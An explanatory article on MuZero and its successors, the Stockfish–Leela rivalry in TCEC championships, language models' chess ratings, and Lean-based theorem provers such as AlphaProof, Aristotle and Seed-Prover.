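loss = Σₖ₌₀⁵ lᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ) + Σₖ₌₀⁵ lᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + Σₖ₌₁⁵ lʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + c‖θ‖²

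Each l measures an error. The first sum compares the predicted move probabilities with π, the share of the search's visits that each move received at that point in the game. The second compares the forecast with z, and the third compares the predicted reward with the real one, u. As in AlphaZero, the last term discourages large parameters.

In board games, z is the final result, and there is no reward term. An Atari game can last half an hour, so z is instead the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's estimate of later rewards. When there is an error at the fifth step, training also adjusts h and every earlier use of g, which pushes the network towards hidden states that remain useful several moves later.

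MuZero learns the rules as a by-product of training. Illegal moves never occur in the stored games, so the network soon gives them very low probabilities. It also learns that nothing changes after a game ends, so a search that continues past checkmate should keep returning the same value.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) wrote in *MuZero* that the program masters these games "without needing to be told the rules". That is true of its lookahead, but the program still relied on some built-in knowledge. It received a list of legal moves for the current position, though not for imagined ones, and the real game still enforced the rules and declared the winner. Its designers also chose the format for the moves and, in chess, gave the network the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

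### Results in board games and on Atari

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its network used 16 blocks of layers for each position in the search, compared with AlphaZero's 20. To explain this, DeepMind suggested that MuZero's hidden state carries forward work done on earlier positions, whereas AlphaZero's network analyses every board from scratch. Both programs ran 800 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second, so the comparison tested fast play.

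Researchers convert Atari scores to a percentage scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 307, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, or 3,659% on this scale. The previous record holder, R2D2, learned which actions lead to higher scores without any model of the game.

| 57 Atari games | MuZero | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 2,041% | 1,921% |
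| Mean score | 4,999% | 4,025% |
| Screen frames of experience per game | 20 billion | 37.5 billion |
| Training time | 12 hours | 5 days |

MuZero beat R2D2 on 42 of the 57 games. Its lead in median score is small, and the median doesn't show that it failed completely on some games. MuZero scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human tester scored 4,753 points. Rewards in that game are rare, and a program that never finds one has little to learn from. MuZero also scored below the human in five other games.

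MuZero's scores also depended on luck in training. Its reported score in Q*bert was 72,276, but ten repeated training runs averaged 237,394, with a standard deviation of 193,266. A win or loss against R2D2 on a single game may therefore be weak evidence of which system is better.

### Where more search helped

Schrittwieser and colleagues report that in Go, a fully trained MuZero gained more than 1,000 Elo when its time per move rose from 0.1 seconds to 50 seconds. It kept pace with AlphaZero, which had the exact rules, even when its searches were about a hundred times as long as those in its training. This is the best evidence that the learned rules were good enough, because with a poor model MuZero should fall further behind as it searches deeper.

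In Atari games, extra search after training helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 simulations per move. MuZero played well even when it simply followed the network's first choice. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* suggests that the model was less accurate for Atari, which fits the blurry pictures that Guei and colleagues obtained. A poster for the paper says instead that the network alone already played many of the games perfectly. Both explanations are probably right. MuZero averaged the maximum score of 21 in Pong, so more search could not have raised it.

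Search helped more during Atari training. In Ms. Pac-Man, versions that ran more simulations per move learned faster and finished with higher scores. DeepMind also replaced MuZero's learning method with one like R2D2's, which uses no search. That version learned more slowly and finally scored far lower than the full MuZero.

### Limits and later versions

MuZero, like AlphaZero, needed a separate network for each game. The board games it played had no hidden information, and according to the paper, the method does not directly address games that do, such as poker. The dynamics function predicts a single outcome for each action, so it cannot represent a roll of the dice.

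MuZero also needed 20 billion frames of experience per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at the Atari console's 60 frames a second. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, and made up for some of the difference by searching positions from earlier games again with the latest network. Its median score was 731%, well below the full version's but far above the 431% of the best earlier program with the same amount of experience.

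Later versions removed several of these limits. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Stochastic MuZero for games of chance such as backgammon, Sampled MuZero for very large or continuous ranges of actions, and MuZero Unplugged for learning from existing records. These versions made the algorithm more general, but it still usually produced one specialist network per task.

Training a single network for many tasks proved harder. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained UniZero, a descendant of MuZero, on eight Atari games at once. It quickly mastered Pong, but its performance in the more complex Seaquest improved for a while and then collapsed. They attribute this to the easy games, whose updates to the shared parameters outweighed those from the hard ones. Their own system, ScaleZero, matched single-task agents in tests covering 26 Atari games, 18 control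 tasks and four text games. Splitting part of the network into "experts" and sending different inputs to different experts helped most. MuZero's descendants can therefore be general models, at least at this scale, but ScaleZero succeeded partly by letting parts of the network specialise.

### Unnecessary is not the same as useless

DeepMind's series shows that a program can reach superhuman strength in these games without learning from human examples, exploiting Go's symmetries or using the rules in its search. But DeepMind used a great deal of computing power, including 1,000 TPUs for each board game just to play MuZero's training games. The series fits the "bitter lesson", the view that computation beats built-in knowledge in the long run, but it can't show how much that knowledge would help somebody with 30 graphics cards.

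*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (David Wu, 2019) provides much better evidence on that. Like AlphaZero, Wu's program KataGo learned from self-play without human games, but it also used some knowledge specific to Go. It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero's approach, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics cards. That is equivalent to about 1.4 years on a single card, compared with 74 years for ELF.

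One of KataGo's additions shows how built-in knowledge can reduce the computation needed for training. AlphaZero learns only who won each game. If it lost because it misjudged one corner, it needs many games to discover which part of the board caused the loss. KataGo also learned to predict the final score and who would own each point on the board, so its training could correct the mistake in that corner directly. Giving the network information about the game as input also helped, and Wu concluded that AlphaZero was "far from obsoleting" such input features.

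Wu attributes much of the fiftyfold saving to general improvements rather than to knowledge of Go. For example, searching deeply on some moves and only briefly on others produces more finished games for the same computation. Even general improvements may not carry over to every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the best way to divide computation in Go may not be the best in chess.

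Whether a developer should also leave out the rules depends on the task. *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) compared AlphaZero and MuZero on nine-by-nine Go and Othello with modest computing power, and concluded that the better choice may vary with the game. The rules of chess are short and exact, so leaving them out saves almost no human work. MuZero's approach is more useful for tasks such as controlling a robot, where nobody can write down exactly what each action will do.

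## Chess engine championships since 2018, and language models at chess

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could enter it in a championship. In January 2018 Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, and others announced Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's published method. Volunteers built it and run its training games on their own computers. By June 2025 Leela had played more than 2.5 billion games against itself, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

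Leela, which uses AlphaZero's method, has repeatedly played Stockfish, the leading specialist engine, in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). An outside organiser has kept the record of these games, which now covers almost eight years.

### How the championship works

A TCEC season takes a few months. Engines play in divisions, and the top two in the Premier Division play a 100-game final called the superfinal. Developers can submit new versions between stages. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors, and since Season 12 the organisers have also provided graphics cards for engines with large networks, such as Leela.

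The organisers choose the openings, and each engine plays every opening once as White and once as Black. Most of these openings are deliberately unfair. Top engines rarely lose from an equal position, so the organisers look for openings that give one side a comfortable advantage, as the African Chess Confederation explained in a report on Season 23. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* reports that the draw rate in that final was 47% and that the engines had almost no freedom to choose their opening variations. In Season 14 the draw rate was 81%.

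### From parity to twelve titles in a row

Leela entered TCEC's lowest division in April 2018 and won one of its 28 games, because its opponent crashed. In February 2019 it lost the Season 14 superfinal to Stockfish by a single point. The table covers every superfinal since then. The scores for Stockfish's titles come from Chessdom, and those for Leela's two titles come from *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum discussion opened by Uski (2026).

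| Season | Ended | Winner | Runner-up | Score | Draws | Winner's lead in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Feb 2019 | Stockfish | Leela | 50.5–49.5 | 81 | 3 |
| 15 | May 2019 | Leela | Stockfish | 53.5–46.5 | 79 | 24 |
| 16 | Oct 2019 | Stockfish | AllieStein | 54.5–45.5 | 81 | 31 |
| 17 | Apr 2020 | Leela | Stockfish | 52.5–47.5 | 71 | 17 |
| 18 | Jul 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 53.5–46.5 | 61 | 24 |
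| 19 | Oct 2020 | Stockfish | Leela | 54.5–45.5 | 73 | 31 |
| 20 | Feb 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 53–47 | 78 | 21 |
| 21 | Aug 2021 | Stockfish | Leela | 56–44 | 74 | 42 |
| 22 | Apr 2022 | Stockfish | KomodoDragon | 59.5–40.5 | 63 | 67 |
| 23 | Nov 2022 | Stockfish | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | 63 | 60 |
| 24 | Apr 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 52–48 | 64 | 14 |
| 25 | Oct 2023 | Stockfish | Leela | 52–48 | 50 | 14 |
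| 26 | Jun 2024 | Stockfish | Leela | 57–43 | 52 | 49 |
| 27 | Jan 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 58.5–41.5 | 47 | 60 |
| 28 | Sep 2025 | Stockfish | Leela | 57.5–42.5 | 43 | 53 |
| 29 | Apr 2026 | Stockfish | Reckless | 59–41 | 36 | 63 |

Up to Season 18 the two programs were almost evenly matched, and either could have won any of their four superfinals with a little luck. Across those matches, Leela won 56 games and Stockfish 52, for a total of 202 points to 198.

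From Season 19 onwards, Stockfish has a clear lead. In nine superfinals against Leela, it won 227 games, lost 129 and scored 499 points out of 900, an average lead of about 38 Elo. That margin is too large to be luck over 900 games, but luck can explain much of the change between seasons, since the score in a 100-game match can easily be three or four points away from what the engines' relative strength would predict.

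Leela missed the Season 29 superfinal. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* gives the Premier Division scores as 35 for Stockfish, 34 for Reckless and 31 for Leela, from 56 games each. Reckless, by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors, was first submitted to TCEC in August 2024. Like Stockfish, it combines alpha-beta search with a small neural network. Uski pointed out that Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the division, though in only eight games. Leela has also scored at least 41.5 in every superfinal it lost, slightly more than Reckless scored in Season 29.

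One missed final would therefore mean little, but Leela has also slipped in Chess.com's rival championship. In January 2026, after 52 games of a semi-final, it was last of six engines with 23 points, against Stockfish's 30, according to scores that Uski posted in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reported in 2025 that at least six engines were now strong enough to compete for a place in the superfinal, where three used to dominate.

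As of early December 2026, Season 29 is the latest with a completed superfinal. Leela remains close to Stockfish in shorter events. It won two of TCEC's Swiss tournaments in 2024, and in November 2026 it lost the TCEC Cup final 12.5 to 11.5.

### How Stockfish's small network works

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network, as an alternative to the engine's hand-written scoring. Yu Nasu had invented NNUE for shogi engines, and shogi programmers ported it to Stockfish. So a specialist chess engine improved greatly by using a method that works in more than one game.

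The inputs are yes-or-no facts about the board. Each one combines the square of a king with the type and square of another piece, for example "White's king is on e1 and a white knight is on g1". There are 64 squares for the king, ten types of other piece and 64 squares for that piece. With one more input per king square, left over from shogi, *Stockfish NNUE* gives the total in the 2020 version as

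64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024

The network has one such set of inputs for White's king and another for Black's. Nearly all of them are off at any moment, with at most 30 on in each set, because a chessboard never holds more than 30 pieces besides the kings.

Every input has a list of 256 learned weights. The first layer adds up the lists of all the inputs that are on, which gives 256 sums for each king. This layer holds about 10.5 million weights. The later layers are tiny and need only about 17,000 multiplications to turn the 512 sums into a score for the position.

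Now suppose White moves the knight from g1 to f3. In each set, one input switches off and another switches on, and everything else stays as it was. The program can update each sum without starting again:

new sum = old sum − weight for the knight on g1 + weight for the knight on f3

If the first sum was 41 and the two weights are 3 and 8, the new sum is 41 − 3 + 8 = 46. Doing this for all 512 sums takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Adding up 30 full lists for each king would take about 15,000. A capture takes one more subtraction per sum, to remove the captured piece. A king move takes more work because every input in that king's set includes the king's old square, so the program has to add up that set from scratch. In *NNUE*, Näf calls the stored sums the accumulator and says they make evaluation very fast even on regular processors.

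This suits alpha-beta search for two reasons. The search moves through the tree one move at a time, so each new position differs by a piece or two from one it has just scored. It also needs each score immediately, because that score may let it skip the rest of a line. Graphics cards are fast when they process many positions together, but alpha-beta search can't easily supply positions in batches. An ordinary processor can do a single small calculation quickly.

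*The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* estimates that NNUE slowed Stockfish from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million, while Leela examined about 40,000. With NNUE, Stockfish evaluated positions more accurately and still searched over a thousand times as many as Leela.

The Stockfish developers trained the network on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. The network therefore learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one.

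#### What NNUE gained

In August 2020 the Stockfish team compared the new evaluation, NNUE, with the hand-written one. NNUE was 93 Elo stronger in 60,000 fast games on one processor thread and 89 Elo stronger in 40,000 somewhat longer games on eight threads, each with a margin of error of about two points. A month later the team released Stockfish 12, which typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against version 11 as it lost.

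Little of this gain showed in Stockfish's results against Leela. Stockfish scored 53.5 points in Season 18 with hand-written evaluation and 54.5 in Season 19 with NNUE. Leela had improved between the seasons, and matches between two versions of the same engine tend to exaggerate the difference between them. Stockfish won the first of its twelve consecutive titles in Season 18, before it adopted NNUE, but the network is still the best explanation for its later lead. According to Stockfish's wiki, as quoted on Lichess, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker by the time the developers deleted it in August 2023.

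### Stockfish's debt to Leela

Leela soon became a better source of training data for Stockfish's network than Stockfish itself. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, the Leela team supplied billions of positions with Leela's evaluations, and the Stockfish developers combined them with billions of their own. They called the free use of both collections "essential for the progress made". For Stockfish 18, they could train networks on more than 100 billion positions of Leela data. For Stockfish 19, they used a strong Leela network to rescore all the training positions, by then hundreds of billions.

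In rescoring, the developers replace each training position's stored evaluation with one from Leela's network. That network is far too slow for Stockfish to use during a game, but the developers only have to run it once per position. Stockfish's small network then learns to approximate Leela's evaluations with a fraction of the computation, so Stockfish keeps its speed.

It is hard to say how much of Stockfish's lead depends on this. Stockfish beat Leela by an average of 26 Elo in Seasons 19 and 20, before version 14, so it evidently didn't need Leela's data to win. Its average lead in their seven superfinals since then was 41 Elo, but the increase could be partly luck, and the developers changed many other things in those years. Training the current network without any of Leela's scores would be a much better test.

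Human knowledge of chess has also returned, now as inputs to the neural network. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. A larger network could work these out from the positions of the pieces, but a small one has little spare capacity. Inputs specific to Go had already helped KataGo.

Leela has become more specialised too. In 2022 its developers switched to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and the Leela Chess Zero blog describes a two-year search for chess-specific improvements to it. By late 2024 most of Leela's networks learned from data saved from earlier self-play runs instead of starting from random moves as AlphaZero did. The superfinals since 2021 have therefore matched a specialist engine trained partly by a general method against Leela, whose developers have adapted a general method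 to chess.

### How Stockfish's lead compares with AlphaZero's

Stockfish's 57.5–42.5 win in Season 28 corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(57.5 / 42.5) ≈ 53 Elo

AlphaZero led Stockfish 8 by 52 Elo points in their 2018 match, and Stockfish won Season 28 by the same margin. But AlphaZero won 96% of the decisive games, while Stockfish won only 63% (36 of 57) in Season 28. That season used unbalanced openings, in which even the weaker engine often wins when it has the better side.

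The openings may also favour Stockfish. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recalled that Stockfish had defended unbalanced openings much better than Leela in Season 19. In Season 20 the engines had five wins each after 70 games, and then Stockfish won nine of the last 30 and lost three. A match from the normal starting position, like AlphaZero's, hardly tests how well an engine defends unbalanced openings.

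Critics thought hardware had favoured AlphaZero in 2017, but it now makes Stockfish's lead look more impressive. Uski, a forum member, complained that Leela needs eight top graphics cards, costing about €20,000, to match Stockfish on a €500 processor. This is a rough estimate, and TCEC's own machine is far more powerful than any home computer. Still, Stockfish is clearly the better engine for anyone on a budget.

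Stockfish and Leela would probably both beat the AlphaZero of 2018. In 2021 the Stockfish team said version 14 was at least 400 Elo stronger than version 7, a top engine in 2016. That is a gain of about 80 Elo a year. AlphaZero's lead over version 8 was far smaller. Leela is within 60 Elo of Stockfish, so it must have improved almost as fast. Leela, which uses AlphaZero's method, lost the title by a small margin, and the method is still one of the best ways to build a chess engine.

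### How well language models play

General models are far weaker at chess than both kinds of engine. According to The Spectator's *LLM chess*, the first version of ChatGPT made elementary blunders and illegal moves when people set it against Stockfish in late 2022.

Progress since then has been uneven. Slatton (2023) reported in September that an OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at around 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player, and never attempted an illegal move. It beat Stockfish at a setting he estimated at 1700 and lost respectably at 2000. GPT-4, a chat model, had failed completely in his earlier test. Unlike GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct simply continued text, and chess games on the internet are mostly text in a standard notation. Slatton suspected that the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant had made GPT-4 worse at chess.

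In August 2025 Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament for eight leading language models, which OpenAI's o3 won. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the event, conceded that Stockfish and AlphaZero "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". The Spectator called the play "woeful", though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. Almost all the games began with the Sicilian Defence, one of the most written-about openings.

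In February, Kelly (2026), a product manager at Google DeepMind, reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings, well ahead of the older Gemini 2.5 models. Kelly says the models rely on pattern recognition and "intuition", much as people do, whereas an engine calculates millions of positions.

#### Ratings and illegal moves in 2026

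*ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote of a benchmark's results in July, ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro first with a rating of 1149, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 1119. Both ratings are at the level of a casual player. The benchmark also measures "coherence", the share of a model's moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games without any illegal move. GPT-5.4 scored highest with 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.810, so at most 19% of its games did.

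According to Claude's summary, models make these mistakes because they lose track of the board. Its evidence is a test in which giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. Working out which moves were legal was clearly a large part of the problem. But Claude Opus still failed 27% of the time when it only had to copy a move from the list, so some of the trouble must lie in following instructions.

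Transformers can play much better chess. Researchers trained one with 270 million parameters, small for a language model, to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each possible move. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess without searching ahead. That network can only play chess, so the weakness of general models has more to do with their training than with the type of network.

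#### Why the ratings disagree

Published ratings for language models differ by hundreds of points. *Deep Research Report* (2026), a compilation of chess ratings, lists o3 at 758 on one benchmark and also reports that Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated its rating at about 1,200. One user played ChatGPT against weakened versions of Stockfish and estimated its rating at about 1,600 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation (*ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*).

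Elo is partly to blame. Because it measures only differences between players, each benchmark has to tie its scale to some player whose rating it takes as known. The benchmark that gave o3 its 758 is *LLM Chess* (2025), which tested more than 50 models against an opponent that moves at random, and the best ones against the engine Komodo Dragon at several levels of skill. If a model scores 25% against a level rated 1,000, its own rating is

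1,000 + 400 × log₁₀(0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 809

Dragon's ratings come from Chess.com and, according to the benchmark's *LLM Chess* leaderboard, aren't comparable with FIDE's. If the same level of Dragon were rated 1,200 on FIDE's scale, the model's rating would be 1,009 for the same play.

*LLM Chess* lets a model ask for the board and a list of legal moves, but a model that keeps giving invalid answers loses the game, so its rating depends partly on how reliably it follows instructions. Many models in the December 2025 paper struggled to finish games or to consistently beat an opponent that plays random moves. Reasoning models did much better than the rest.

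None of this affects the comparison with engines. *Deep Research Report* gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3,653 on a list for computer programs. If that rating were on the same scale as the language model's 1,149 in ChessBench, the model could expect to score about one point in two million games against Stockfish. Even if the true gap were 1,000 Elo smaller, the model could expect about one point in 6,000 games.

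#### Without an engine

A language model that can run programs could get its moves from Stockfish or write a simple engine. These tests are meant to prevent that, so the ratings measure what the models can do by themselves. *LLM Chess* only lets models see the board, list legal moves and make a move, and Kaggle's tournament did not let them call an engine.

*Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains 100 positions that each have one best move according to Stockfish. Epoch AI generated the positions by computer, so models can't have memorised them. A model may write up to a million tokens, or pieces of words, while it thinks, but its only tool is for submitting the answer. When the benchmark came out in December 2025, the best model solved less than 40%. Epoch AI also gave five people 20 of the puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, solved 75%,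 and a player rated 1700 solved 47%.

In October 2026 Epoch AI fixed some technical faults, such as models running out of tokens before they had answered, and retested every model it could. The scores were broadly similar to those from the first version. The July ratings in *ChessBench* predate the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may well play better, but they would need to gain more than 2,000 Elo to compete with a chess engine.

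## AlphaProof and other systems that prove theorems in a formal language

A chess program can learn from self-play because the rules determine who has won. No such rules settle whether a proof written in prose is correct, so people have to check it, which is slow. Referees spent four years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and could only say that they were 99% certain of it (Kung, Song et al., 2026, *LEAP*). A program that learns by trial and error needs millions of proofs checked, and AlphaProof uses the formal language Lean to check them.

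### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both the language of the proofs and the program that checks them. This complete proof shows that 2ab is never greater than a² + b²:

```
theorem two_ab_le (a b : ℝ) : 2 * a * b ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 := by
  have h : 0 ≤ (a - b) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (a - b)
  nlinarith [h]
```

The first line states the theorem for any real numbers a and b, and the proof follows the word "by". The first step of the proof records the fact that (a − b)² is at least zero and names it h. This follows from sq_nonneg, a theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of proved results. The last step is a tactic, a command that carries out part of a proof. The tactic used here, nlinarith, tries to derive an inequality from known facts. It only has to multiply out h, which gives a² − 2ab + b² ≥ 0, and move 2ab to the other side.

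If the author had claimed that (a − b)² is greater than zero, Lean would have rejected the step, because the claim is false when a equals b. A human reader could easily miss this. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Lean then checks everything else and reports the gap, so a program can outline a long proof and fill in the gaps later.

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and Lean supplies one without human judgement. A proof scores 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. But Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) report that their system "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved, because somebody had left a hypothesis out of the Lean version.

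### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof needed problems to practise on, but people have written far more mathematics in ordinary language than in Lean, so Gemini translated about a million problems into Lean. It produced many versions of each, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a total of 80 million formal statements. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them. If a statement was false, it could try to disprove it, and in the main stage of training it spent half of its attempts on disproof.

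The network that writes the proofs has three billion parameters, which is small for a language model. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, the AlphaProof team first trained it on 300 billion tokens, then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, each pairing the state of an unfinished proof with the tactic that came next. AlphaZero had started from random moves, but a prover that started from random text would hardly ever earn a reward, much like MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge, because random text is almost never a valid proof. Mathlib examples still made up a tenth of the training data during the main stage of reinforcement learning.

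AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's search. A position is now a list of goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic. A chess network can give a probability to every possible move, but a tactic can be almost any piece of text, so AlphaProof's network writes six candidates at a time and can add more later in the search. The search also had to handle tactics that split one goal into several. To prove a statement for all whole numbers, for example, a prover might treat even and odd numbers separately and then have to prove both cases. *Aristotle* describes a similar search that picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest of the resulting goals, because the tactic is no use unless every goal can be proved.

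Whenever the search finds a proof, Lean checks it and the network trains on its steps. The improved network then guides later searches, as in AlphaZero. Training focused on problems at the edge of AlphaProof's ability. The system started with 250 simulations per problem and allowed 17% more after each failure, up to 16,000. Problems it had already mastered got a thousandth of the weight of those it classed as interesting.

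For the hardest problems, AlphaProof uses another stage, which *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls test-time reinforcement learning. The system generates a very large number of variants of the problem and trains on them. If the problem concerns every whole number n, one variant might set n to 2 and another might ask for a weaker bound. Proving the easier variants teaches the network techniques that may work on the original.

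Some AlphaProof proofs are very short. Problem 2 of the 2020 Olympiad gives four positive numbers, a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d, that add up to 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1

One of AlphaProof's published proofs has two steps. It applies a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages, then runs the nlinarith tactic with a few hints. Many of the other published proofs are almost unreadable.

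AlphaProof, a specialist system, would have had few problems to learn from without the translations by Gemini, a general model. A developer who had given up general models would have needed another way to get enough problems.

### The 2024 Olympiad

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem. These included the hardest problem of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the problem selection committee, marked the solutions for Google DeepMind. All four solutions received full marks, for a silver-level total of 28 points. The gold threshold was 29, which only 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

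That score overstates how well the two systems did compared with human contestants, because they had people translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on a problem, while students get two sessions of 4.5 hours.

AlphaGeometry 2 combines a fast deduction engine with a language model. It doesn't use Lean, which has poor support for geometry. The engine applies the rules of geometry to a diagram until it can derive nothing new. If that doesn't produce a proof, the language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. In 2024 the model added a point E that made a right angle with two corners of the triangle, which created the pairs of similar triangles that the proof needed. The search took 19 seconds. AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the Olympiad geometry problems of the previous 25 years, compared with 53% for its predecessor. Its developers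 based the language model on Gemini's design but trained it from scratch on artificial geometry problems, so it is much more specialized than AlphaProof.

### How far extra computation helped

In a November 2025 *Nature* paper, Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past Olympiad problems, excluding geometry. They measured computation as the time a single TPU would need.

| Computation per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
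|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time training | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time training | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The last row uses 360,000 times as much computation as the first. AlphaProof's score in number theory nearly doubled, but it still failed on four out of five combinatorics problems. On past problems from the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates, it solved 35% in geometry and 67% in number theory, its lowest and highest results, using 500 TPU-days per problem. According to Nature Asia, the paper acknowledges limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

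Formal provers were generally weak at combinatorics. Its problems often define new objects that Mathlib has no ready theorems about, and facts that are obvious from a picture can be tedious to state in Lean. One 2025 Olympiad problem depends on the fact that a straight line can cross at most two sides of a triangle. Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, found this cumbersome to justify in Lean, and Aristotle solved the problem algebraically instead.

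### Formal provers on the 2025 problems

In 2025 Aristotle proved five of the six Olympiad problems in Lean, enough for a gold medal. It uses the same kind of search as AlphaProof, but its network has over 200 billion parameters, more than 60 times as many as AlphaProof's, and it also reasons in ordinary language. Aristotle first drafts an informal proof and breaks it into lemmas, small results that each need only a short argument. It then writes the lemmas in Lean, and the search tries to prove them. If the search can't prove some of them, Aristotle revises the list and starts again.

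The Lean stage corrected mistakes in Aristotle's drafts. In one draft, Aristotle mixed up sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease only at some point. The proof failed as written, but its main idea was sound, and Aristotle fixed the gap while formalising it. A grader might have missed this error in a prose solution. Aristotle also found that four exercises in a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao were false as stated, and gave counterexamples.

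ByteDance's Seed-Prover officially scored 30 points, a silver, though it is sometimes also credited with gold, including in Harmonic's paper. ByteDance Seed (2025) reports that the system fully solved four problems in three days and got two points for a partial solution to Problem 1. The geometry problem took it two seconds. It needed another four days to prove Problem 1, and that proof ran to 4,000 lines.

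Unlike AlphaProof, Seed-Prover writes whole proofs and uses Lean's error messages to revise them. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting that uses the most computation, which the system needed for three of the five problems it eventually proved. In this setting, the system starts with about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. If the problem concerns an unknown function, for example, the conjectures might say that the function always increases or that it never takes the same value twice. The system tries to prove or disprove each conjecture, and over several days it accumulates thousands of proved facts. It then attempts the main proof using a few hundred of the most useful ones.

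By December 2025 the next version had proved the same five problems in 16.5 hours, for a score of 35, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed Prover 1.5* (2025). That was a large improvement, but Gemini had scored 35 within 4.5 hours in July, writing in English. Formal provers had matched the best general models' score, but they were slower, and Aristotle and the original Seed-Prover had also needed people to translate the problems into a formal language.

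### General models learn to use Lean

In early 2026, specialists still had a clear lead at writing proofs in Lean. PutnamBench contains 672 past Putnam problems in Lean. On its January leaderboard, reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), OpenAI's general model GPT-5 had solved 28 problems, the open specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 86, and Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581. However, GPT-5 was allowed only ten tool calls, while Seed-Prover 1.5 used the equivalent of ten days on one AI chip for each problem.

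*LEAP* shows why general models did so badly. Kung and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 128 attempts at each of 60 Olympiad-style problems. It solved 20% of the basic ones and 3.3% of the advanced ones. When they gave it a correct proof in English to translate into Lean, both percentages stayed the same. Gemini evidently had trouble writing long Lean proofs without a mistake.

LEAP addressed this by having Gemini draft a proof, translate it into Lean and use the error messages to correct it. If that fails, Gemini divides the theorem into lemmas, and LEAP stores the proved ones for reuse. With LEAP and no special training in Lean, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 70% of the problems, compared with 48% for Aristotle and 5% for specialised models working without such a system. Kung and colleagues designed both LEAP and the benchmark, so the exact margin deserves some caution.

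*h1* tests whether even LEAP's instructions are necessary. In h1, a general model edits a Lean file, sees any errors after each edit, and can search Mathlib or test a fragment of proof. If a submitted proof fails, the model summarises what it has learned and continues. It is not told to plan or divide the theorem into lemmas. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the PutnamBench problems with one run per problem. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, it solved 598, more than Seed-Prover 1.5, for about a dollar per problem.

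Solutions to old Putnam problems may have been in the models' training data. The 2026 Olympiad is a better test, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol before the contest. In h1, the model proved all six problems in Lean for about $8 each. Axiom's AxiomProver also proved all six.

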